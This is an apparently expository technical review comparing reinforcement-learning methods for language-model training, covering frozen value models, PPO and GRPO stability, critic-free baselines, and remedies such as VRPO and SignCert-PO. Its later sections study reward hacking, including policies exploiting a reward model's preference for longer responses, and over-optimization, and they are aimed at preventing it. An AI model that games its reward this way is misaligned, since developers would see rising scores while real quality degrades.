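*Lean and Mean* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; titled *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* in its ICLR 2026 version) introduced Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), which applies a frozen value model to preference training. DVPO trains a "global value model" on the data that would otherwise train a reward model. Each response has one label, either a reward model's score or +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. The value model learns a value for every token from these labels, using bootstrapped targets.

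The value model also takes as input a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, which should indicate how that policy tends to continue. The team then freezes the value model and trains the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty. The advantage is the value model's output for the chosen token, normalized over the batch. There is no separate reward, so the frozen model's output acts as a reward for each token, and an error that favors one token over another directly affects the update.

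Results on two benchmarks, both scored by language models, were good:

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the team | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
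| | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 27.4 |

DVPO's margins over PPO were tiny for the first model and larger for the other two. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DVPO also cut the time per training step from 23 seconds to 13 and memory per GPU from 41 gigabytes to 28.

The team attributes the gains to token-level feedback, but its own example gives some reason to doubt this. The question is whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. One response begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The value model gives "not" a high value of 0.21, as it should. But it gives "is" −0.26 in the first response and −0.62 in the second, although the text up to that point is identical. Those values should be equal unless the model read different samples of the policy's answers for the two responses.

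### Whether a critic adds information

DVPO's theoretical argument is that training a critic during PPO is redundant, because the reward model is fixed once preference collection ends and the critic learns only from the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that a pretrained reward model and a pretrained value model provide equivalent guidance. One can compute values from rewards by averaging over the possible continuations, or recover rewards from values by subtracting the next step's value from the current one. If both models are accurate, they produce nearly the same policy gradient.

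A critic trained on a fixed reward model's scores can't learn anything new about what people want. But the value of a token also depends on the policy, which changes with every update. A critic that trains on new responses learns how the current policy finishes them. The preference data can't contain that information because people labeled it before that policy existed.

Suppose the policy can either guess an answer, which is right half the time, or start a derivation, which it completes correctly 30% of the time. An accurate critic initially assigns guessing the higher value. If training then improves the later steps until 80% of derivations succeed, a critic that keeps learning will eventually value the derivation more highly, but a frozen critic will still value the guess more highly. In reinforcement learning theory, using one policy's values to choose actions can improve on that policy,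 but reaching the best policy generally requires re-estimating the values repeatedly as the policy changes.

The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the frozen model is accurate for the policy in training. That assumption could hold throughout a run only if the sampled answers contain enough information about each new policy. The proof includes those answers in the state but doesn't address whether they contain enough. The paper also calls the value model "policy-agnostic", but an accurate value function depends on the policy unless all policies finish a response equally well. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot.

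To support freezing, the team reports that its value model picked the better of two responses 68.1% of the time on held-out preference data for Llama 3 8B, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. But this test ranks finished responses, so it doesn't measure how well either model predicts the outcome of an unfinished one. RFPO's stable AUC during training has the same limitation, because it is also computed from scores at the end of a response.

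Direct tests show that value predictions are more accurate when the predictor has information about the policy. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, GPT-5 estimated an 8-billion-parameter model's chance of finishing partial solutions correctly. Its mean squared error fell from 0.164 to 0.129 when the prompt included that model's size and average success rate. The paper's own trained critic had a much lower error of 0.051.

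*$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions made before the response begins. Given only the problem, a 72-billion-parameter reward model separated problems a policy would solve from those it would fail with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.69. This is a hard test for reward models, which are trained to score responses. A value model trained alongside the policy reached 0.83 to 0.90.

They also built a value model that needs no updates during policy training. It reads 256 earlier problems together with the policy's success or failure on each, and scored 0.88 to 0.91. On problems absent from its training data, its score fell to about 0.70, while the conventional value model was close to guessing. So a frozen model can partly track a changing policy if it is given fresh results. DVPO's model reads only the policy's answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that these may not be enough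 to tell apart policies whose responses begin alike.

A follow-up method, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), uses this frozen model only for the baseline, which combines the model's prediction with the rewards of a few sampled responses. The reward still comes from outside the value model, so a wrong prediction mostly adds noise to the updates and doesn't give the policy a new target to exploit.

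## PPO and GRPO compared for stability

When a verifier supplies the reward, PPO uses its critic only to help compute advantages, and GRPO uses a group average instead. Most developers of open models have chosen the group average. Wei and colleagues list the developers' usual reasons as lower memory use, simpler software and distrust of critics' predictions. But some of PPO's reputation for instability comes from comparisons that ran it with an unsuitable λ.

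### How λ distorts the comparison

DeepSeek-AI compared the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default λ of 0.95, but nearly matched it at λ = 1. The company still preferred GRPO because PPO needs λ to be tuned and requires memory and compute for the critic.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open project that trained Qwen2.5 models to reason, also found PPO sensitive to λ. The critic started from the same base model as the policy, with a random value head. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 out of 1, while at λ = 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. With λ = 1, PPO trained stably without a KL penalty on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

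The largest of these models scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for a model that DeepSeek-AI had trained from the same base with GRPO. It also needed only a tenth as many training steps. But the two projects used different training data, and each step in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used 8,192 responses, so the comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms.

Other comparisons disagree about which method is better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, reports that the Logic-RL project found PPO at λ = 1 well ahead of GRPO in accuracy and reward. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 250 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and got a reward of 0.5665 with PPO and 0.5747 with GRPO, a difference so small that it could easily be chance.

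The distrust of critics has some basis. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2025) that PPO's critics were poor at ranking alternative steps in a solution. But Hu and colleagues report that their critic gave lower values to repetitive text. Hu, Han and colleagues illustrate this in the project's online notes with one bad, repetitive response, coloring each token by its value. The two findings are compatible, since detecting repetition is probably much easier than choosing between two plausible steps.

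A critic that recognizes repetition can help even at λ = 1. Suppose a response gets stuck in a loop and earns 0, and the critic predicts 0.6 before the loop and 0.05 inside it. The tokens up to and including the one that starts the loop get an advantage of −0.6, while the thousands inside it get only −0.05. If half the group succeeded, GRPO would give every token −1. Both methods' average updates have the same direction, apart from GRPO's weighting of prompts and lengths, but the critic removes most of the noise from tokens written after the response had failed.

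### What counts as stable

Researchers use "stable" to mean at least three things. Often they mean that the reward doesn't collapse and the policy keeps writing varied, coherent text. They may also mean that runs with different random seeds end up with similar scores. For researchers worried about side effects, a stable run also preserves behavior that the reward doesn't measure, such as reasonable response length, well-calibrated confidence and skill on other problems.

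A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, every run might converge smoothly to the same exploit. Reward and accuracy curves show most crashes, but measuring variation between runs takes several seeds, and detecting side effects takes separate tests.

### Noise, bias and batch size

Wei and colleagues carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Most of the runs used two small simulated control tasks: Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a two-legged robot run. PPO and GRPO used the same policy update rule but computed advantages differently.

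The team judged each method by the direction of its gradient, because popular optimizers largely ignore the gradient's size. Two quantities determine how good that direction is. The alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 means they point the same way. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

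$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The batch gradient is the method's average gradient $\mu$ plus noise that averages to zero, so its component in the true direction averages $c\lVert\mu\rVert$. The noise also makes the batch gradient longer, and its squared length averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the average component by the typical length, which is the square root of this average, gives the formula.

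Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$, but they can't raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$ through the bias derived earlier. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$, because including a response's own reward in the group mean shortens the average gradient without changing its direction.

If PPO has lower alignment but enough of an advantage in noise, it leads with small batches. Write $k$ for the square of GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's, and $\nu_G$ and $\nu_P$ for the two noise scales. GRPO then overtakes PPO at

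$$B^* = \frac{\nu_G - k\,\nu_P}{k - 1}$$

The table below applies the formula to invented but plausible values.

| Responses per batch | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 2,000) | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.80, ν = 500) | PPO, light bootstrapping (c = 0.95, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2,048 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version at about 2,170 responses and the lightly bootstrapped one at about 8,260. With very small batches, heavy bootstrapping is best despite its bias, because noise is the main source of error.

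Wei and colleagues tested the formula in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million simulated episodes. The formula's typical error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onward, and heavily bootstrapped PPO lost more alignment as training continued. PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic made the direction worse without reducing noise.

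GRPO's gradients are noisier on longer tasks. In HalfCheetah, its noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. GRPO multiplies a single reward by the sum of one gradient term per action, and each extra term can add variance. GRPO also needed larger batches to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO on longer tasks. In Pendulum, it did so at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions per episode, 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200.

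### Language-model results

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 10,000 math problems with three random seeds. They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO usually used 16, but their batches contained the same number of responses.

The PPO runs used length-adaptive GAE, where a lower α means more bootstrapping. The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the average score on two terminal benchmarks.

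| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
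| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

Heavily bootstrapped PPO fell behind GRPO in mathematics once batches were large, by 2.0 points at a batch size of 1,024 and 1.2 at 4,096. This would be expected if the critic's bias remained after larger batches had averaged out the noise. It also suggests that even a pretrained critic can be too inaccurate for such heavy bootstrapping. The team tested its account of alignment and noise with gradient measurements only in the control tasks, so the account is still an inference for language models.

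When computing power is limited, the critic can be worth using. PPO with α = 0.5 scored 33.8 on terminal tasks using an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed a larger batch and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. Including the 50 GPU-hours spent pretraining the critic would bring PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute.

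Besides being pretrained, PPO's critics received extra information. In mathematics, they saw the reference answer and a worked solution. In terminal tasks, they saw the grading tests and the state the computer should end up in. Hiding this information from the mathematics critics changed the benchmark average by no more than 0.3 points. The team didn't run the same check for terminal tasks, where PPO had its largest lead. It also trained each terminal policy only once, so the results don't show how much runs vary.

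These experiments measure how efficiently each method learns better than they measure stability. The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so a run that peaked and then crashed could score as well as one that stayed at its peak. PPO scored higher on average, but its runs were not clearly more repeatable. At a batch size of 4, the standard error across seeds was 0.5 points for GRPO and 0.6 to 1.2 for the PPO versions. At 1,024, it was at most 0.2 for all of them. Three seeds are too few to measure this variation well.

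### Repairing PPO step by step

Qi and colleagues tested for crashes more directly, on the small set of problems their model could already solve. After their new clipping rule made training stable at λ = 1, they lowered λ to 0.99 as a stress test and looked for changes that made training stable again.

The next repair was to bound the critic's predictions. The reward was always 0 or 1, but an ordinary value head can output any number. The team passed the raw output $z$ through a function that keeps it within the range of possible rewards:

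$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}$$

This removed the extreme predictions, and the training reward approached 1.

Bounding would also make the initial error much smaller for a critic copied from a reward model. A raw output of −4.87, like the one Huang and colleagues saw at the start of a summary, would become 0.06. But the bounding function is so flat there that the gradient for correcting a given error would be about a twenty-fifth of its size at $z = 0$, so the critic might take longer to correct the error that remains. This prediction rests only on arithmetic and would be worth testing.

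Qi and colleagues then trained the critic on the final reward instead of bootstrapped targets, while keeping the policy's λ at 0.99. This made the policy's reward more stable and learning faster.

The team also stopped normalizing advantages over each batch. As a policy approaches full reward, its advantages should shrink toward zero, so that training changes it less. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps them large. If the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, an advantage of 0.01 that is only noise becomes 0.5. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same, but the score on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, held up better.

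Removing normalization brought only a modest gain on a larger set of problems, probably because the policy was still far from solving them all. That may also be why *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained stably with normalized advantages.

The last repair was length-adaptive GAE. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the model learned the training problems fastest and would have looked best on training reward alone, but its AIME score fell after an early peak. At λ = 1, the score didn't fall in this way, but the model learned more slowly. With length-adaptive GAE at α = 0.4, the model learned faster than at λ = 1, and its AIME score declined less than at λ = 0.99.

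In larger experiments on about 40,300 mathematics problems, the resulting method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), outperformed both Dr. GRPO and a PPO-style method that lacked only BPCO's bounded predictions and unnormalized advantages. All methods received the same number of responses and used the new clipping rule. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the PPO-style method stopped improving on AIME 2025 within the first 100 steps. BPCO reached a much higher score and also beat Dr. GRPO. But when training started from the base version of that model, BPCO and Dr. GRPO were roughly tied.

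BPCO also worked on open-ended tasks with no single right answer, where a language model graded responses against a list of criteria. It learned faster than Dr. GRPO on these tasks, though Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. However, these comparisons exclude the critic's compute and memory.

Wei and colleagues still normalized advantages over each batch when they trained with PPO. Their finding that PPO tied with GRPO at large batch sizes may therefore understate how well a repaired critic can do.

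Li and colleagues, who trained policies against a frozen critic with RFPO, blame large, noisy updates for instability. The new clipping rule and the unnormalized advantages fit that explanation well, because both limit how far a single batch can move the policy and neither directly makes the critic more accurate. But the team was still normalizing advantages when it bounded the critic's predictions and changed its training targets. Normalization holds the overall size of the advantages fixed, so these two repairs probably helped by making the advantages more accurate, which means a good critic is still needed even when updates are limited.

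### Giving the critic more information

Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, so a bad critic could make the policy's updates noisier but could not bias them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several kinds of reasoning task, with two or three seeds each. They initialized the critic as a copy of the policy with a new value head and pretrained it for only 20 steps.

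This ordinary critic beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym, a mix of automatically generated puzzles. It did slightly worse on CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's input or output, and clearly worse on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. The critic has to solve much of the Sudoku puzzle itself to predict success from a half-filled grid.

The team then gave critics privileged information, meaning information hidden from the policy. On Sudoku, a critic that received the solved grid outperformed both the ordinary critic and the group mean. In CodeIO, the critic received the three other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, and it again outperformed both. The policy sampled those responses independently, so they can't bias the gradient.

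Privileged information helped more here than in the mathematics experiments by Wei and colleagues. Their critics had 200 pretraining updates, so they may have had less to gain from it. A reference answer may also reveal less about an unfinished solution than a solved grid reveals about an unfinished Sudoku. Qi and colleagues found that a reference answer sped up learning on their small problem set, but the AIME score peaked and declined earlier. On their larger set, the reference answer improved the score.

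Another option is to rely on the critic only as far as its predictions deserve. TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, mixes the two baselines:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

Here $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is RLOO's baseline. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, so the critic has no influence at first. After each batch, the algorithm finds the value of $\rho$ that would have best predicted the rewards and moves $\rho$ toward it. The new weight applies only from the next batch on, so a response's reward never affects its own baseline.

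A mixture makes sense because the group mean is a noisy estimate. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the leave-one-out mean from a group of 8 has a standard error of 0.19. Doubling the group to 16 reduces this only to 0.13. TETHER outperformed the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku.

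TETHER gave the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, so the critic must eventually have predicted rewards well there. Yet relying on the ordinary critic alone worked worst on Sudoku. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's poor early predictions slowed the policy's initial learning and that the delay compounded. If they are right, a badly initialized critic can do lasting harm even at λ = 1, through noise alone. But TETHER started with the group baseline and still finished behind the group baseline used alone, so poor early predictions may not be the whole explanation.

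### Crashes without a critic

Removing the critic doesn't prevent crashes. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four critic-free methods on a 104-billion-parameter base model, using the same data and learning rate for each. The methods differed only in how they computed the policy gradient.

DAPO and CISPO both strengthen the updates for tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. PPO's clipping can remove a token's gradient, whereas CISPO limits the probability ratio but keeps every token's contribution to the gradient. GSPO computes its loss over whole responses.

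CISPO raised the reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The faster methods were also less stable. CISPO was the most prone to entropy collapse, in which the policy gives one option for each next token so much probability that it stops sampling alternatives. GSPO avoided entropy collapse, but its responses grew only slightly longer, so Tang and colleagues considered it unsuitable for teaching a base model to reason.

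They attribute the trade-off to the low probability a base model gives the tokens it needs for step-by-step reasoning. Amplifying unlikely tokens teaches reasoning quickly but also amplifies numerical errors. Developers usually sample responses with one program and train the policy with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

In a run without a KL penalty, the gap between the sampling and training programs' probabilities kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. Training remained stable with the penalty. In another comparison, a run that used only the sampling program's probabilities in the ratio collapsed within about 800 steps. A run that instead took the current policy's probability from the training program remained stable.

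These crashes happened in training without a critic. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used a critic and trained stably without a KL penalty, but the critic may not be the reason. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* made one policy update from each batch of fresh responses, whereas the batches in the *Ring-Zero* setup were 16 times the size of the portion used for each update, so later updates relied on responses from an older version of the policy.

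Even when training doesn't crash, the policy can change without much gain in reward. When Tang and colleagues raised the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses became much longer, but the reward barely improved.

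## Training against a learned reward model without a critic

The verifiers in the last set of comparisons rarely misgrade an answer, so those experiments mainly tested how efficiently PPO and GRPO learn. A reward model trained on preferences makes many more mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them whether or not it trains with a critic. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that language-model training with this kind of reward model doesn't need a critic.

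### A response as a single action

Ahmadian and colleagues first argue that the noise reduction from PPO's critic isn't worth the bias it adds when fine-tuning a language model. That trade can be good when a policy starts from random weights and its gradients vary widely, but a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In a fine-tuned Llama 7B, they found that the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had more than 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. With so few likely tokens at each step, they expected the noise to be tolerable without a critic.

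The second argument is that the task has no real intermediate steps. The reward model scores only the finished response, and writing a token changes the text in a completely predictable way. One can therefore treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action, as in a bandit problem. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update for this single action is

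$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Treating the response as one action gives the ordinary token-level update with the same advantage for every token. The only restriction is that the baseline can't change as the response unfolds. The KL penalty adds a small difference. With one action, every token's advantage includes the penalty for the whole response, while a token-level method can leave out penalties from earlier tokens. Those penalties don't depend on the current token, so including them adds only noise.

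Two tests supported the argument about noise. In PPO runs with Llama 7B, the reward fell steadily as the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved training.

The argument is best supported for short responses, since the critic-free policies in the dialogue experiments wrote only about 50 to 60 tokens on average. The control-task experiments by Wei and colleagues showed that GRPO's noise can grow quickly with the number of actions, so a policy that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning may well benefit from a critic even if it starts with equally strong habits.

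### How much of PPO's deficit came from the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against reference answers from the dataset. One of the methods was vanilla policy gradient, the paper's name for PPO without clipping or bootstrapping. It uses the critic only as a baseline.

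| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B | Tokens per response, Llama dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | Running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | Other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
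| RLOO, 4 responses | Other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

The paper concludes that PPO is the wrong method for preference training, but the results in its table are much stronger evidence against bootstrapping than against critics. Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic, closes 83% to 90% of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE. Removing the critic as well adds only 0.3 to 3 points. Still, a decent critic should beat REINFORCE's baseline, a running average that ignores the prompt. This one didn't, so it probably predicted rewards poorly.

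PPO's very short dialogue responses suggest the same thing. All of these methods included the KL penalty in the reward, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and REINFORCE's averaged 47.2. A critic whose predictions are too low would explain the difference, because with λ below 1 it favors ending early. This is a guess, since nobody checked the critic's predictions. The short responses may also account for part of PPO's low win rate, because GPT-4 picked the more helpful response and 16 tokens leave little room for a helpful answer.

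RLOO's further gains over REINFORCE come from a better baseline and probably also from more data, since larger groups give it more samples per step.

The paper also calls RLOO robust to reward noise and to the strength of the KL penalty. The researchers tested this against RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one, but not against PPO. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 to the reward model's output, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO. Under stronger KL penalties, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model. These results favor learning from all the samples over learning only from the highest-scoring one, but they don't show how a method with a critic would have compared.

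Fresh random noise is also a mild kind of error because it averages out over many responses. A reward model's consistent preference for a confident tone doesn't average out. Ahmadian and colleagues leave over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, to later work. They also measured win rates at the checkpoint with the highest reward, so the table can't show whether quality later declined.

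### Two other baselines

In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had made a similar case against PPO, pointing out that generating a response is fast, that text changes predictably and that the reward covers the whole response. The name combines REINFORCE with the argmax operator, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. For each prompt, the policy generates one extra response by always choosing the most likely token, and the reward for that response is the baseline. This baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, so the update stays correct on average.

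*REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. The paper argues that estimating advantages separately for each prompt may introduce bias, can make the policy overfit to easy prompts, and leaves it vulnerable to reward hacking. It reports robust performance with several reward models.

One plausible reason for the vulnerability is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which can turn small, meaningless differences in score into large advantages, as in the earlier example of four correct answers whose scores differed only because of their length. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps such differences small.

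### What remains of the reward model

RLOO, GRPO, ReMax and REINFORCE++ use the reward model's final score but drop the token-by-token predictions that PPO gets from a critic initialized as a copy of the reward model. If the reward model adds half a point for a confident tone, all four methods push the policy toward sounding confident, as PPO does.

As one would therefore expect, critic-free methods don't win consistently on preference rewards. In the DVPO experiments described earlier, PPO and GRPO were each ahead in three of the six comparisons.

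### Whether a critic can filter a bad reward

Random error in the reward model's score may also be a reason to keep the critic. A critic-free method passes that error to every token. With a critic and λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of only 0.08 in the advantage of the 50th token from the end. The rest comes from the critic's predictions, which contain less random error because they are learned from many earlier responses.

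Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, designed a critic to strengthen this effect. It compresses its internal state into a short random code $z$ and predicts the reward from the code. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (V(z) - \hat{R})^2 + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + 0.5\,L_{\text{ent}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the critic's training target. The second term charges the critic for the information it carries into the code, so that it should keep only what clearly helps to predict the reward. For the last two terms, the team attached a frozen word-prediction layer to the critic. These terms train it to make confident predictions and to assign high probability to the correct tokens, at the 80% of positions where it is most uncertain. Zhu and colleagues expected this to keep the critic's attention on meaningful words.

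In their main test, they trained Qwen3 8B to answer phone calls on a user's behalf, using a reward model trained on 36,000 labeled examples. GPT-4o used a fixed rubric to score the policy on completing the task, covering the details and communicating well. The table shows the average of the three scores. In the run labeled "PPO, modified reward model", they applied their design to the reward model instead of the critic.

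| Step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| 50 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 88.1 |
| 150 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 85.3 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| End | 36.2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 83.8 |

GRPO collapsed first, then PPO, while VRPO declined only slightly. Average response length rose sharply under GRPO and PPO but barely changed under VRPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to the policy exploiting the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher.

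VRPO's best score was no higher than PPO's at step 50, so its benefit was preventing damage from further training. That is still valuable, because a developer can't tell from the training reward when to stop. But VRPO also ended slightly below its starting score.

Averaging out random error can't explain this result, because if the reward model overrates long answers, their average score really is higher, and a critic trained to predict that average learns the same preference. VRPO's critic could hold the exploit back only if its predictions left out the length preference and λ was below 1, so that the predictions partly replaced the score. The filter would then work by adding a bias that happens to oppose the reward model's. It could also filter out a good quality that the critic fails to recognize. The paper doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the modified critic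 just slowed the policy's drift.

GRPO was the only critic-free method in the dialogue test, but a second experiment suggests that its collapse may have had little to do with lacking a critic. The team trained on mathematics problems with unreliable answer keys, made by taking the majority answer from a model's five attempts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average score over seven benchmarks started at 22.4. It fell to 14.4 with GRPO, 18.6 with REINFORCE++ and 20.6 with PPO, but rose to 23.7 with Dr. GRPO and 25.1 with VRPO.

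Dr. GRPO also has no critic, but it beat PPO by 3 points on the weaker model and by 2 points on the stronger Qwen3 8B. So GRPO's extra divisions, which Dr. GRPO removes, seem a likelier cause of its collapse in mathematics than the missing critic. VRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO on the weaker model comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it amounts to three of the 30 problems.

### When an error reverses the update

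With any baseline, the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often happens because errors in the reward model give the advantage the wrong sign.

Suppose a policy writes three summaries of similar quality, and the reward model overrates the worst one by 0.06 points. If the points are log-odds, an error of that size would raise a predicted human preference rate from 50% to 51.5%.

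| Summary | True quality | Reward model's score | Correct advantage | Advantage from the score | After GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.06 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.46 |
| B | 1.02 | 1.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −1.39 |
| C | 1.07 | 1.07 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.93 |

The update now makes the worst summary more likely. RLOO makes the same error, because its advantages here are 1.5 times those of Dr. GRPO and so have the same signs. A critic wouldn't prevent the error either. If it correctly predicted 1.03 before the first token, summary A would still get an advantage of +0.03 at that point.

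Without GRPO's division, the mistaken update is tiny, and it does lasting harm only if the reward model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Errors that produce large advantages are more dangerous. Ono and colleagues suggest that formulaic or wordy responses can earn high scores from features that only happened to accompany good answers in the preference data. A slightly different reward model might score such a response far lower.

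They measure this fragility by asking how far the weights of the reward model's output layer would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign. Let $h_j$ be the reward model's internal features for response $j$, and $\bar{h}$ the group's average. The output layer is linear, so changing its weights by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

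$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

An advantage's sign is fragile if the advantage is small or the response's features in the reward model are far from the group's average. The proposed method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5.

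The method reverses some updates rather than only ignoring doubtful responses. It sets $\varepsilon$ to reverse a fixed share of the updates in each batch, between 10% and 50% in the settings the team tried. This can also reverse the update for an unusual response that really is better.

The experiments used a stronger model in place of human judges to measure true quality. This model labeled the preference pairs for a smaller reward model, which then trained the policy. The stronger model also compared the final responses with reference answers. The table gives win rates on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Of the three earlier remedies, one uses several reward models, one limits the policy to familiar responses, and one subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

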